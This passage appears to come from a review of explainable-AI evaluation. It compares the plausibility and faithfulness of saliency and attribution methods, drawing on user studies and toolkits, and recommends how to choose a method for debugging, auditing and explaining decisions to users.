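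Other recent studies are smaller or have more mixed results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts were right 81.7 per cent of the time with saliency maps and 75 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether software had correctly aligned X-ray images with a 3D scan for surgery. Their accuracy was 54.7 per cent without AI and 68.1 per cent with AI and explanations. Explanations also raised trust, but people still struggled to overrule the AI when it was wrong. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps, so even a well-chosen saliency map may not be the best explanation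 to show a user.

### Matching the score to the purpose

Current guidance mostly treats the two scores separately. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists plausibility as a separate goal. EvalxNLP, a software package by Dhaini and colleagues, reports three plausibility scores, four faithfulness scores and two measures of explanation complexity. Dhaini and colleagues advise choosing a method by the property that matters most for the use case, such as faithfulness for developers who are debugging.

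According to Dhaini and colleagues, ferret, which like EvalxNLP is a package for text models, has five attribution methods and six scores for evaluating them. Captum, a general library, has 22 methods but only two scores, neither of which measures plausibility. EvalxNLP also includes a language model that turns the importance scores into sentences. This may help lay users, but fluent sentences could make an unfaithful heat map more convincing, and nobody has tested whether they do. The 20 people who rated the software did so before the developers added the language model, and they rated how easy and satisfying the software was to use, not whether it led them to a better method.

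For debugging, plausibility should play no part in choosing the method. The developer is looking for cases where the model relies on something a person wouldn't, and a method chosen because its highlights look human is more likely to miss them. It is more sensible to choose using several faithfulness scores on the developer's own classifier, along with a planted shortcut of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend. Once the method is chosen, plausibility is useful for sorting its explanations, because the least plausible ones are worth reading first.

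*Auditing* needs faithfulness even more, since the company under audit benefits from explanations that look innocent. An auditor usually has a specific suspicion, for example that a lending model uses an applicant's postcode. Comprehensiveness addresses this more directly than sufficiency does, because it tests whether the output changes when the evidence is removed. Better still, the auditor can change the postcode and see whether the output changes, without using an attribution method. People who want to contest a decision also need faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who disputes a decision by pointing to words that the model wrongly ignored, a complaint that makes sense only if the highlights accurately show what the model ignored.

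*Communicating with users* is the strongest case for using plausibility, but as a second step. A developer can first discard every method that is clearly less faithful than the best one, or no better than random, and then choose the most plausible of the rest. For the nine classifiers above, keeping only variants within 3 points of the best masking score changes the choice for just one, the CNN on film reviews, where saliency (L2), the most faithful variant, replaces LIME. Plausibility falls from 0.125 to 0.115, and the masking score improves by 10 points. Discarding variants that are no better than random would still exclude most or all of them for the two better classifiers of film reviews.

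The developer should then test the chosen method with the people who will use it, and include wrong predictions in the test. Jin and colleagues propose scoring methods by how strongly the plausibility of their explanations correlates with the correctness of the predictions. In one of their studies, 16 explanation methods applied to brain tumour grading reached correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4. Schlegel and colleagues would measure what people do after seeing an explanation, since a reader may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim.
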